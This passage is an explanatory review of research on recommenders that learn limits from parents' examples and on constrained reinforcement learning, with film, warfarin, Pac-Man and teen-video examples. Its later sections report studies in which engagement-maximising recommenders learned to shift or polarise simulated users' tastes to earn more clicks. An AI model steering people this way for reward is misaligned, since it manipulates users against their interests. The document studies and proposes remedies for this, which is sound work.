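SEP-Table and XGBoost, a widely used machine learning method, each predicted 78.7% of answers correctly, but SEP-Table took 22 milliseconds to train and XGBoost took 109. A random forest, another common method, predicted 76.5% correctly. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues say that SEP-Table performed best overall. However, its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.733 compared with 0.731 for XGBoost, a difference far smaller than the variation in either method's scores between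 test runs. They left the competing methods on their default settings, so tuning might have put one of them ahead.

SEP-Table's main advantage is therefore that people can inspect how it reaches an answer. Its main weakness is that it needs earlier answers about the same reason. It would have nothing to look up for a customer who wanted to jump the queue because a wasp had stung him, although most people could judge the case at once. The study set out to model this ability to handle new cases, but the prediction test didn't measure it.

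The study also covers only one rule, and Awad and colleagues describe it as research into what people think is right, not what is right. Even a perfect prediction that most people would let Noah watch the war film wouldn't show whether his parents would. The service would have to ask them or learn from their past decisions.

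## Learning the limits from examples

Parents can often judge a film more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. Nicholas Mattei, who worked on this problem at IBM, told VentureBeat that for much online content "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". He and his colleagues built a recommender that learns a parent's limits from examples of allowed and forbidden content. Their algorithm adapts a standard method for learning what people like.

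### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that receives a description of the situation, called the context, picks one option and receives only that option's reward. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). For example, a service that recommends a cartoon to a child gets feedback on whether the child enjoyed it, but not on whether the child would have preferred a documentary.

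The service therefore faces a trade-off. If it always recommends what has worked best so far, it may never discover something the child would like more, but experimenting too often makes the child sit through a lot of bad films. Researchers measure both mistakes by regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices available.

Thompson sampling is a way to decide when to experiment. The system estimates each option's average reward and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It then draws a random number from each option's range of plausible averages and picks the option with the highest draw.

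Suppose a service has recommended cartoons 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and documentaries twice, with an average of 0.5. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the uncertainty about an average of *n* rewards is 0.3/√*n*, which is 0.03 for cartoons and 0.21 for documentaries. Documentaries get the higher draw, and are therefore recommended, about 32% of the time. If they still average 0.5 after 100 recommendations, this falls to about 1%.

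With contexts, the system learns a weight for each feature, such as a genre, and adds up the weights that apply. For each arm it stores a matrix *B*, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector *g*, which starts at zero. After receiving a reward *r* in context *c*, it updates them:

*B* ← *B* + *cc*ᵀ

*g* ← *g* + *rc*

estimated weights = *B*⁻¹*g*.

If the only feature is a constant 1, the estimate is the sum of the *n* rewards seen so far divided by *n* + 1. Three rewards of 0.8 give 2.4/4 = 0.6, and 99 of them give 79.2/100 = 0.792. As rewards accumulate, the estimate moves from near zero toward the true average, and the random draws vary less.

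The method is still in use. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it to choose exercises meant to increase learners' skills as much as possible.

### Adding a teacher

The algorithm that Balakrishnan and colleagues designed is called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling. It has two phases:

1. In the teaching phase, the system sees a context and picks an option, and a teacher marks the choice 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The system learns to predict permission in the same way that it would learn to predict reward.
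2. In the live phase, the system makes real recommendations and learns from the rewards. It gets no more feedback about permission, because the parent may not be around to give it.

For each option in the live phase, the system draws one number from its reward estimates and another from its permission estimates. It recommends the option with the highest

score = σ × sampled reward + (1 − σ) × sampled permission.

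Someone has to choose σ, which lies between 0 and 1. In IBM's demonstration, parents set it with a slider.

Suppose the choice is between a horror film with a reward of 0.9 and a permission of 0.1, and a cartoon with a reward of 0.5 and a permission of 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

| σ | Horror film | Cartoon | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Cartoon |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Cartoon |
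| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Cartoon |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Horror film |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Horror film |

The limit therefore works like a penalty unless σ is 0, although Balakrishnan and his co-authors call it a constraint. A low σ can still make it very strict. Rewards run only from 0 to 1, so the forbidden film can't be chosen over the other one if its permission is lower by more than σ/(1 − σ). That threshold is 1/3 when σ is 0.25, and the gap in a well-taught system should easily exceed it. When σ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, the largest gap possible if permission also runs from 0 to 1.

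Setting σ to 0 creates a different problem, because the system then ignores the child's tastes and picks the film the parent would most clearly allow. Most parents presumably want the child's favourite among the permitted films, but no setting of σ guarantees this. A designer could get it by using a threshold instead, such as an estimated permission of 0.5.

The random draws for permission are also hard to justify in the live phase, because the system is never told whether a film was allowed and so learns nothing from them. It does learn from random draws for reward, since it sees the result. Suppose the parent marked only a few horror films, so the draws for the horror film's permission have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At σ = 0.25, with the other numbers fixed, the horror film beats the cartoon whenever its permission draw exceeds 0.77, which happens about 1.3% of the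 time. This risk doesn't fall however long the child uses the service. Using the average permission instead of a random draw would remove it.

### What the proofs guarantee

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret, which differ in what they compare the system with.

The first compares it with a system that aims only for reward. If the child's favourite films are forbidden, a system that respects the limit earns less reward every time. With the two films above, it loses 0.4 per recommendation, or 40 after 100 and 400 after 1,000. The bound therefore includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. More learning can't remove this loss, because the limit itself causes it.

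The second bound compares the system with the best possible system that also weighs reward against permission. By this standard, regret is sublinear. It grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, so the average regret per recommendation approaches zero. For example, if regret grew with the square root of the number of recommendations, 100 times as many recommendations would produce only 10 times as much regret.

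Neither bound covers behavioural error, the number of times the system breaks the limits it was taught. The ideal system in the second bound may break them too. If its σ is 0.75, it also recommends the horror film, and the algorithm incurs no regret for doing the same. Only the experiments measure behavioural error.

### The film test

The first experiment used ratings from MovieLens. Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in missing ratings by collaborative filtering. MovieLens had no parental rules, so they gave each user a random age group, based on US census figures, and drew up a table of which genres were suitable for which ages. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was unsuitable for the user's age group.

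The system first learned from 200 films and then recommended other films 50,000 times. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs, after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. One agent was given the rules and always followed them.

| Agent | Average regret | Behavioural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Given the rules | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
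| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 |

At σ = 0.25 the system broke the rules about once in 11,000 recommendations, compared with more than half the time when it gave no weight to permission. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that the system made no errors at σ = 0.25, but their table lists 4.6 errors.

The system at σ = 0.25 also had slightly lower regret than the agent that knew the rules, but the difference of 0.007 probably means little. The number of teaching examples can't affect an agent that already has the rules, yet that agent's regret varied by more than that, from 0.207 to 0.229, across versions of the experiment.

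The system learned about each user separately, so a parent would only have to mark examples for one user. Even 100,000 examples came to 1,000 per user, and many were repeats, because 200 films and 100 users make only 20,000 pairs. A patient parent could mark 50 films, and perhaps 100. With about 50 examples per user, or 5,000 in total, the system made 258 errors at σ = 0.25, which is 0.5% of its recommendations. With about 100 per user, or 10,000 in total, it made 31.

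The test was also easier than real life because the arms were the users and the contexts were the films. The system was given a film and chose which of 100 people to recommend it to. If it was a horror film, the system could skip the teenagers and pick an adult who would enjoy it, whereas a family's service has to find another film for the same child.

Because the ages were random, the rules were also unrelated to what people liked, whereas in a real family the forbidden films may be the ones the child wants most. In the experiment, raising σ from 0.75 to 1 multiplied the errors by 11 without reducing regret.

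### The warfarin test

In the second experiment, the limit did reduce the system's reward. The task was to choose a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose correctly. The system chose a low, medium or high dose based on 39 facts about each patient, such as age and other medication, and received a reward if the dose was correct.

The researchers then added two imaginary patient characteristics, assigned at random, and assumed that warfarin would greatly reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. The system was meant to give these patients no dose, and withholding the dose earned no reward. These are the results for 20,000 patients, again after 100,000 random examples.

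| Agent | Average regret | Behavioural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Given the rules | 0.526 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.525 | 170 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| σ = 1 | 0.367 | 5,114 |

We can roughly estimate how much the limit reduces the reward. If a correct dose earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the system at σ = 1 chose correctly for about 63% of patients. Its 5,114 errors suggest that the limit applied to about a quarter of patients. Giving these patients nothing lowers the average reward by about 0.26 × 0.63 = 0.16 per patient. Adding this to the system's regret of 0.367 gives almost exactly the regret of the agent that knew the rules. Regret is therefore calculated as if a doctor's deliberate decision to withhold the drug were a failure.

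At σ = 0.25 the system performed about as well as the agent with the rules. At σ = 0.5 it made four-fifths as many errors as a system with no limit, though the same setting had caused few errors in the film test. With films, the system could usually find another user who would like the film nearly as much, but for the protected patients the only permitted option earned nothing, so the system had a much stronger incentive to break the limit. A designer who had tested σ = 0.5 on films and then used it for warfarin would have removed most of the protection without realising it.

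### Why random teaching worked better

The results above come from teaching with randomly chosen examples. Balakrishnan and colleagues also let Thompson sampling choose the examples, and were surprised that this often worked worse. In the film test at σ = 0, the system made 489 errors after 100,000 such examples, compared with none after random ones.

A likely reason is that Thompson sampling favors choices with high scores, and in the teaching phase a high score means the choice is allowed. Once the system finds allowed choices, it keeps making them, so it gets few examples of forbidden ones and has trouble learning where the limits are.

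More examples of this kind could even increase errors. In the warfarin test at σ = 0.25, errors rose from 765 after 10,000 examples to 4,714 after 100,000. At σ = 0 they stayed below 100, so the system could still identify the most clearly permitted option. One explanation that fits both results is that thousands of approved doses raised the estimated permission for giving the drug in general, which may have left the gap between the forbidden and the permitted option too small to outweigh the reward.

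### Examples that mislead

In both tests the teacher applied an exact table of rules and never made a mistake. Real teachers choose their examples less evenly. Suppose a parent marks ten gentle cartoons as allowed and ten live-action horror films as forbidden. The system can't tell whether the parent objects to horror or to live action, because the two always occur together. The formula above, with a constant feature for every film, gives the following estimated permissions.

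| Film | After 20 examples | After one more |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle cartoon | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Live-action comedy | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Animated horror film | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Live-action horror film | 0.04 | 0.06 |

After 20 examples, the system rates a harmless live-action comedy the same as an animated horror film. Adding one more example, a live-action comedy that the parent allows, separates the two, which another hundred gentle cartoons would not have done.

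Some limits depend on a combination of features. In the earlier example, Noah's parents came to object to graphic violence only in live-action films. If they mark equal numbers of examples of all four combinations, the best weights give graphic live-action films a permission of 0.25 and mild ones 0.75, although the correct values are 0 and 1. The gap between the two is half what it should be, so reward can overcome it at a lower σ. Adding "live action and graphic" as a separate feature solves the problem, but somebody has to know that this combination matters.

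New kinds of film are a greater risk. If the service adds a true-crime genre after the teaching phase, the weight for true crime stays at its starting average of zero, because the live phase never updates it. A comedy about a real murder therefore gets, on average, the same permission as any other comedy. The film test didn't cover this case, since the new films belonged to familiar genres and the users were the same. The matrix *B* records which features have rarely appeared, so a designer could have the system ask the parent about unfamiliar films.

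Occasional mistakes by the teacher matter less. If a parent marks 5% of films wrongly at random, the average permission falls to 0.95 for allowed films and rises to 0.05 for forbidden ones, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9. At σ = 0.25, the gap would still exceed 1/3 unless the parent got a third of the films wrong. But the system learns a consistent mistake as if it were the rule, for example when the parent approves a violent series every time because its poster looks cheerful.

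### How well people teach a filter

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, tested how well ordinary people can teach a limit by asking 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for comments on political YouTube videos. Each participant first labelled 100 comments for testing the filters, marking an average of 35 as unwanted. They then had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing what they wanted to a language model.

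The language model removed the largest share of unwanted comments. This share, called recall, was about 21 percentage points higher than with labelled examples and 23 points higher than with rules. For a typical participant, who had 35 unwanted comments, a 21-point difference means about seven more were removed. Precision, the share of removed comments that were unwanted, was about 10 points lower with labelled examples than with rules.

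Even so, participants found labelling the least demanding method, and it suited people who could recognise what they disliked but couldn't describe it. Those with a clear rule in mind found it frustrating. One wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another worried that if all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the filter would learn to remove comments about Texas, the same problem as with live-action horror.

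A written description avoids this problem, but it has others. Participants found that the language model confused mild insults with serious attacks, and threats with harmless uses of words such as "shoot". Newer models may handle such distinctions better. The participants' filters improved little after the first five minutes. Many participants ended up combining methods, for instance by adding misjudged comments to their descriptions as examples. A parent could do the same with films.

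### Choosing what to ask

People have limited patience, so a system should ask about the examples that matter most. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this when the rewards are known and only the limit is unknown, in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*.

If the nine-year-old's parent has approved *Robot Picnic*, which has a reward of 0.70, the service doesn't need to ask about *Otter River* at 0.50, because it would not choose that film anyway. Of the four films on the account, only *Midnight Attic* and *The Iron Trench* could still be better. With thousands of films, skipping such questions saves a lot of time. The method also skips films that earlier answers have settled. It stops when no film still in doubt could be better than the best one it is confident the parent allows, and then recommends that one.

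This method uses the learned limit as a hard constraint, rather than as a penalty in a weighted score. Lindner and colleagues compared the two approaches in a driving simulation, where the car had to keep to a certain speed while respecting limits such as not getting too close to other vehicles. When they changed the goal to pulling over, the penalty that had worked before was so strong that the car didn't pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the car with the constraint stopped. The researchers had to find a new penalty for each situation but could use the same constraint in all of them.

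The disadvantage is that the method asks too many questions. In the driving test, the version with a mathematical guarantee needed about 100,000 answers. Less cautious estimates of uncertainty reduced this to about 1,000, and the method still found the right solution in the tests as long as the estimates weren't set too low. Even 1,000 answers are too many for one parent, though a service could divide the questions among many parents who want the same limits. The method also allows the system to break the limit while it is learning, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when a child is watching.

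### When the teacher answers only sometimes

Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that feedback about permission stops after the teaching phase. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) instead assumes that the learner gets feedback on both the reward and the constraints after each choice. Real parents fall somewhere in between, since they may object if they happen to walk in during a horror film.

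*Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov, 2023) studies feedback that users give only when they choose to. Its main example is a program that suggests the next word as someone types. If the suggestion is bad, the person ignores it and types the right word, which shows the program what it should have suggested. The program tries to maximise its reward while keeping its suggestions, on average, close to the words people want.

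This feedback is biased because it comes only when people choose to correct the program. If they never do, the program's total shortfall on the limit can grow in proportion to the number of suggestions it makes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the program can always get an answer by giving up a turn, for example by suggesting nothing. A film service could similarly ask the parent before showing anything.

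Asking can reduce the reward, though. Agarwal and colleagues prove that over *T* rounds, no method can always keep both the lost reward and the shortfall on the limit below the order of *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 for each. Reducing the shortfall to 1,000 can push the lost reward above 30,000. An algorithm that does all its experimenting and asking at the start, much as in a teaching phase, achieves the best balance.

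Learning is easier if people stay silent only when the program is nearly right, because silence then counts as approval. That assumption may be fair for someone typing an email, but it is unsafe for a film service, because a parent who says nothing may be in another room and unaware of what was recommended.

### Learning from what people do

A parent's choices may reveal their limits even if the parent won't answer questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer an expert's limits from records of their behaviour. If a parent keeps choosing *Robot Picnic* for a child who would enjoy *Midnight Attic* more, something other than enjoyment must be ruling out *Midnight Attic*. In 2018, Noothigattu and others from the same IBM group extended this kind of learning to systems that take a series of actions.

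The inference works only if the system already knows what the child would enjoy. Even then, several limits can explain the same choices. The parent may be avoiding horror, live action or films that end after bedtime. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates how likely each possible limit is, instead of settling on one. A cautious service could then avoid any film that a likely limit forbids, and ask the parent when this leaves too little to watch.

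A designer who already knows the limit doesn't need to learn it from examples. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) describes a recommender that never shows a category more often than a set limit allows, but someone has to supply the limit first.

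## Limits on a sequence of recommendations

In an invented example, Lena, who is 16, watches a dieting video that gives sensible advice, on an app that plays one video after another. The app predicts a reward of 0.8 for another dieting video and 0.6 for a cooking video, so it keeps choosing dieting videos, and by the end of the evening she has watched thirty in a row. Each video would pass a check on its own, but a whole evening of advice on eating less may harm a teenager.

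The harm comes from accumulated exposure, the total amount of something that a person has seen. To limit it, the designer needs to give each video a harm score that depends on what Lena has already watched. Suppose the first dieting video in an unbroken run scores 0, the second 1, the third 2 and so on. A run of thirty then scores 0 + 1 + … + 29 = 435. If the designer limits the total score to 10 per evening, the app can show at most 20 dieting videos out of 30, for example by repeating two dieting videos and a cooking video ten times. The total reward falls only from 24 to 22.

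Twenty dieting videos may still be far too many, but they fit the budget because each cooking video resets the count. If the harm depends on the total rather than on unbroken runs, every dieting video should count equally against the budget, wherever it comes in the evening. The designer has to find out which is true from research on teenagers, because he or she can't tell from Lena's viewing time.

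### A budget for harm

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices, in which each choice affects the situation for the next one. It has four main parts:

- The state *s* is the current situation, such as how many dieting videos Lena has watched tonight.
- The action *a* is what the system does next, such as playing a cooking video.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state.
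- The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is what the system earns from that action in that state.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning methods use trial and error to find a policy that earns a high total reward.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) and a budget *ξ*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write the limit. In one of the most popular, the system must find the policy that will

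maximise E[Σ *γᵗr*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)]

subject to E[Σ *γᵗc*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *ξ*.

E is the expected value, the average over all users and possible outcomes. The discount *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. This form is popular partly because the cost has the same structure as the reward, so an algorithm can weight the cost by *λ* and maximise *r* − *λc*, much as the ranking methods subtract a shadow price.

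Discounting can badly weaken a limit on accumulated exposure. Suppose each dieting video counts as 1 unit of exposure before discounting, and the discount factor is 0.9. Thirty videos in a row then add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁹ = 9.6, so an evening of nothing else stays within a limit of 10. The thirtieth video counts for only 0.05, although it may do more harm than the first. A designer can avoid this by discounting rewards but not exposure, since the two needn't share a discount factor.

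### How an average allows a bad week

Suppose the app has ten users and limits dieting videos to an average of ten per user per week, without a discount. If nine users see 5 each and Lena sees 55, the average is (9 × 5 + 55)/10 = 10, so the app meets its limit.

The app may even have a reason to concentrate the videos on Lena. Suppose replacing another video with a dieting video adds 0.1 to the app's reward for most users and 0.2 for Lena, who is the most drawn to dieting videos. Each dieting video uses the same amount of the budget, so the app gets the most reward by showing Lena as many as she will watch.

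A policy that treats everyone alike can have the same fault. If each user has a 90% chance of getting 5 dieting videos in a given week and a 10% chance of getting 55, the expected number is still 10.

Other kinds of limit would catch this:

| Kind of limit | Rule for dieting videos | Would nine users at 5 and Lena at 55 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The average user sees at most 10 a week | Yes |
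| Single step | No single video is too extreme | Yes |
| Chance of a breach | At most 1% of users go over 10 | No, 10% do |
| Worst cases | The most exposed tenth of users average at most 10 | No, they average 55 |
| Certain total | Nobody ever goes over 10 | No |

The conditional value at risk is the average over the worst cases. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender by Singh and colleagues that uses this measure to limit users' cumulative exposure to health risks while optimizing for positive feedback.

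Wachi and colleagues note that problems with a limit on the chance of a breach are hard to solve directly, so researchers usually approximate them. The strictest limit in the table may be easier for a recommender to meet than for a robot. A robot can slip, but the app decides which videos to play, so it can count Lena's dieting videos and stop at ten. It still needs accurate labels to identify those videos, and it can't count what she watches on other apps.

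A limit is harder to enforce when it depends on Lena's reactions. For example, the app might be designed to limit how often she stays up late watching, but it can only influence when she stops. Patania, Papini and Ognibene propose a recommender with one module that maximises engagement and another that discourages excessive sessions. They tested it on simulated users who varied in impulsiveness, with 200 runs for each type.

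### Learning when to hold back

The budget works only if someone specifies the cost. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) instead have the system learn the cost from demonstrations. Rossi and Mattei present this method as an extension of the film bandit from single choices to a series of choices.

The test used the video game Pac-Man, not a recommender. Pac-Man scores 10 points for each dot he eats and loses if a ghost catches him. When he swallows a special capsule, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the limit, but showed it to the system only through examples of play. The method has three parts:

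1. One policy learns from the game's own score.
2. A second policy learns from the demonstrations. The system works out which rewards would explain the demonstrated play, then learns to maximise those rewards.
3. A contextual bandit, called the orchestrator, chooses which policy controls Pac-Man at each step. It looks at how far away the nearest scared ghost is.

The orchestrator weights the rewards inferred from the demonstrations by *λ* and the game's score by 1 − *λ*. It also counts each policy's expected future rewards, because a move that breaks no limit now may lead to a breach a few steps later.

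On its own, the policy trained to maximize the score averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The policy learned from demonstrations ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the 1,370 that Noothigattu and colleagues give as an upper limit for a player who eats no ghosts.

With the combined policy, Pac-Man's behaviour changed suddenly as *λ* increased. He ate many ghosts with *λ* at 0.215 or less, and almost none above 0.22. If a parent set *λ* with a slider, most of its range would make little difference to the number of breaches, but a tiny reduction near the tipping point would remove the protection. The tipping point probably also depends on the rewards, as the effect of σ did in the film and warfarin tests.

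At moderate values of *λ*, the orchestrator used the score-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then switched to the other policy until the ghosts were no longer scared. Pac-Man can't break the limit when no ghost is scared, so caution would only lower the score. Anyone watching could also see which policy was in use.

The demonstrations came from a program that the researchers trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, they made it choose a random move 3% of the time. From 100 demonstrations, the system inferred that eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing the game, whereas for the program it was at most twice as bad. The system therefore learned what to avoid, but not how serious a breach was compared with other failures.

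*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used written norms instead of demonstrations and also got an agent that doesn't eat ghosts, which the paper calls "vegan". The policy learned from demonstrations also learned to eat dots and win, so it mixes the limit with the ordinary aims of the game. That makes "ethical" a misleading name for this policy, though *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes the temptation to use it.

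A video app could similarly let an engagement-seeking policy choose until Lena has watched a few dieting videos, then switch to a policy learned from a counsellor's choices. However, the game shows when a ghost is scared, whereas the app may not be able to detect when Lena is vulnerable. Watching dieting videos for a month may also change what Lena wants to watch, while eating ghosts has no such effect on Pac-Man.

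### Gaining by changing the user

Unlike a system that maximises only the next response, a system rewarded for engagement over months can gain a great deal by changing Lena's tastes, because some people are easier to satisfy than others. If Lena came to want nothing but dieting videos, the app could predict her choices almost perfectly. It might therefore recommend videos that engage her less now but make her more predictable later, even if no engineer intended this.

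In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering. They simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each right-wing post this user sees raises the chance of clicking on left-wing posts, up to 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts the same way. The researchers based this rule on studies which found that seeing opposing views can make people more polarised.

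Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post raises the chance of a left-wing click by a tenth of its current value. Showing only left-wing posts yields an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first yields only 0.7 expected clicks from those posts, but raises the chance of a left-wing click to its maximum of 0.75. The other 23 posts then yield 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 18. A short-sighted recommender would never choose this sequence, because at every step it compares a 40% chance of a click on a left-wing post with a 10% chance on a right-wing one.

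Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts to test their reactions. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts for a quarter, and left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's tastes couldn't change in this simulation, and the recommender showed posts that matched them. It used the same strategies on users it hadn't been trained on.

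The simulation shows that a common algorithm can find and exploit a polarising effect if one exists, but not that one exists, because the researchers built the effect in. They also compared the system with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The alternative earned a similar reward, so a strategy of polarising users wasn't necessary for good results, yet training kept producing one. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side, which also polarised users a little.

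One remedy is to reward the system for the engagement that the user's original tastes would predict, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But if a school trip got Lena interested in politics, the app would still treat her as uninterested. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers need a way to tell natural changes in taste from those the system induces.

### Penalising induced changes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose such a method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of past recommendations and choices to learn how users' tastes develop. They then use the model to predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change those tastes.

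Carroll and colleagues judge the predicted changes by defining some shifts as "safe" and treating large departures from them as suspect. One standard is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A departure from these standards may be harmless, but Carroll and colleagues prefer to be cautious.

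Suppose Lena's interest in dieting videos starts at 0.2. It would rise to 0.3 with random recommendations, but the app's recommendations raise it to 0.9. An engagement-maximising system scores another dieting video at 0.9. Carroll and colleagues instead add the scores under her current, initial and natural preferences, which gives 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. A nature video that scores 0.6 under all three gets 1.8, so the system now ranks it above the dieting video.

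All the users in the tests were simulated. Their tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the system could gain by steering users towards those tastes. The table shows average totals for each type of recommender. "Long-horizon" systems maximise future reward as well as the reward from the next response.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
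|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty got the most engagement, but its recommendations were worthless judged by what users had initially wanted. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, but less.

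With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "slightly lower". The short-sighted system without a penalty had higher engagement than that, so a platform that earns money from engagement would have little reason to adopt the penalised long-horizon system. The higher sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised systems to raise it.

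A real platform can't observe people's true preferences, so it would have to rely on the learned model for both training and evaluation. In this test, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The model may be good enough to compare two recommenders, but a platform that used it to enforce a minimum sum of 5 would have approved the worse one.

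### Which changes of taste are legitimate?

People often welcome a change in their tastes. If a music service introduces Lena to jazz and she grows to love it, this counts against the service by the standard of her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody wants a system designed to keep people's tastes fixed, so they add the natural standard.

Their ideal is how a person's tastes would develop if that person could see and take in everything on offer and fully control the process. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute. Lena might never find jazz in a random selection from millions of songs. Random selection isn't neutral either, since it shows people more of whatever is common in the catalogue. On TipTop, people who had avoided toxic posts saw more of them when posts were selected at random.

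Kasirzadeh and Evans look at why the system makes a recommendation, rather than where the user's tastes end up. On their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change the user. This excludes accidental changes but includes some good ones. For example, a piano app exploits tampering if it starts with simple pieces because they help learners to enjoy harder ones, which keeps them practising for longer.

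However, the learner signed up for that change, while Lena never asked the video app to make her more interested in dieting. Prior agreement is therefore a better test than the size of the change, though people can't agree in advance to tastes they can't yet imagine. Asking them afterwards has a different weakness. After a month of dieting videos, Lena may say she is glad she found them, but the videos may have changed the standard by which she judges.

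It also matters whether people can notice a change and resist it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people whose opinions drift towards what a platform recommends. In its simulations, users who kept clicking at the same rate ended up with opinions much like the recommendations, while those who clicked less and less kept their own. Lena could resist this way only if she noticed her interests drifting, which is difficult when the change is gradual.

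### Evidence from real users

Simulations can follow users for any length of time and repeat the same month with a different recommender, but they depend on assumptions about how people change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) contrasts them with field studies, which observe real behaviour but usually for short periods and within limits that platforms set.

Making simulated users more realistic doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated by a language model browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. Psychologists have reported a similar effect of repeated exposure in people. But the model's training data may include descriptions of that effect, so the simulation could be reproducing the theory rather than testing it.

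Experiments with people have found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. They manipulated the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which mostly show people one political side, and "rabbit holes", which become more extreme over time. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes.

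This is good evidence against the idea that one session of slanted recommendations changes people's politics. It is weaker evidence about months of use, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*). An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also warns that academic experiments can't feasibly detect effects below a certain size. A small change in each session could still matter if it accumulated.

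Longer experiments give mixed results. The seven-week experiment on X changed some political opinions, whereas a month of random posts on TipTop had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The type of content may matter more than its political leaning. In comments on an experiment on X during the 2024 US election, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert cautioned that the experiment measured only short-term effects during a heated campaign.

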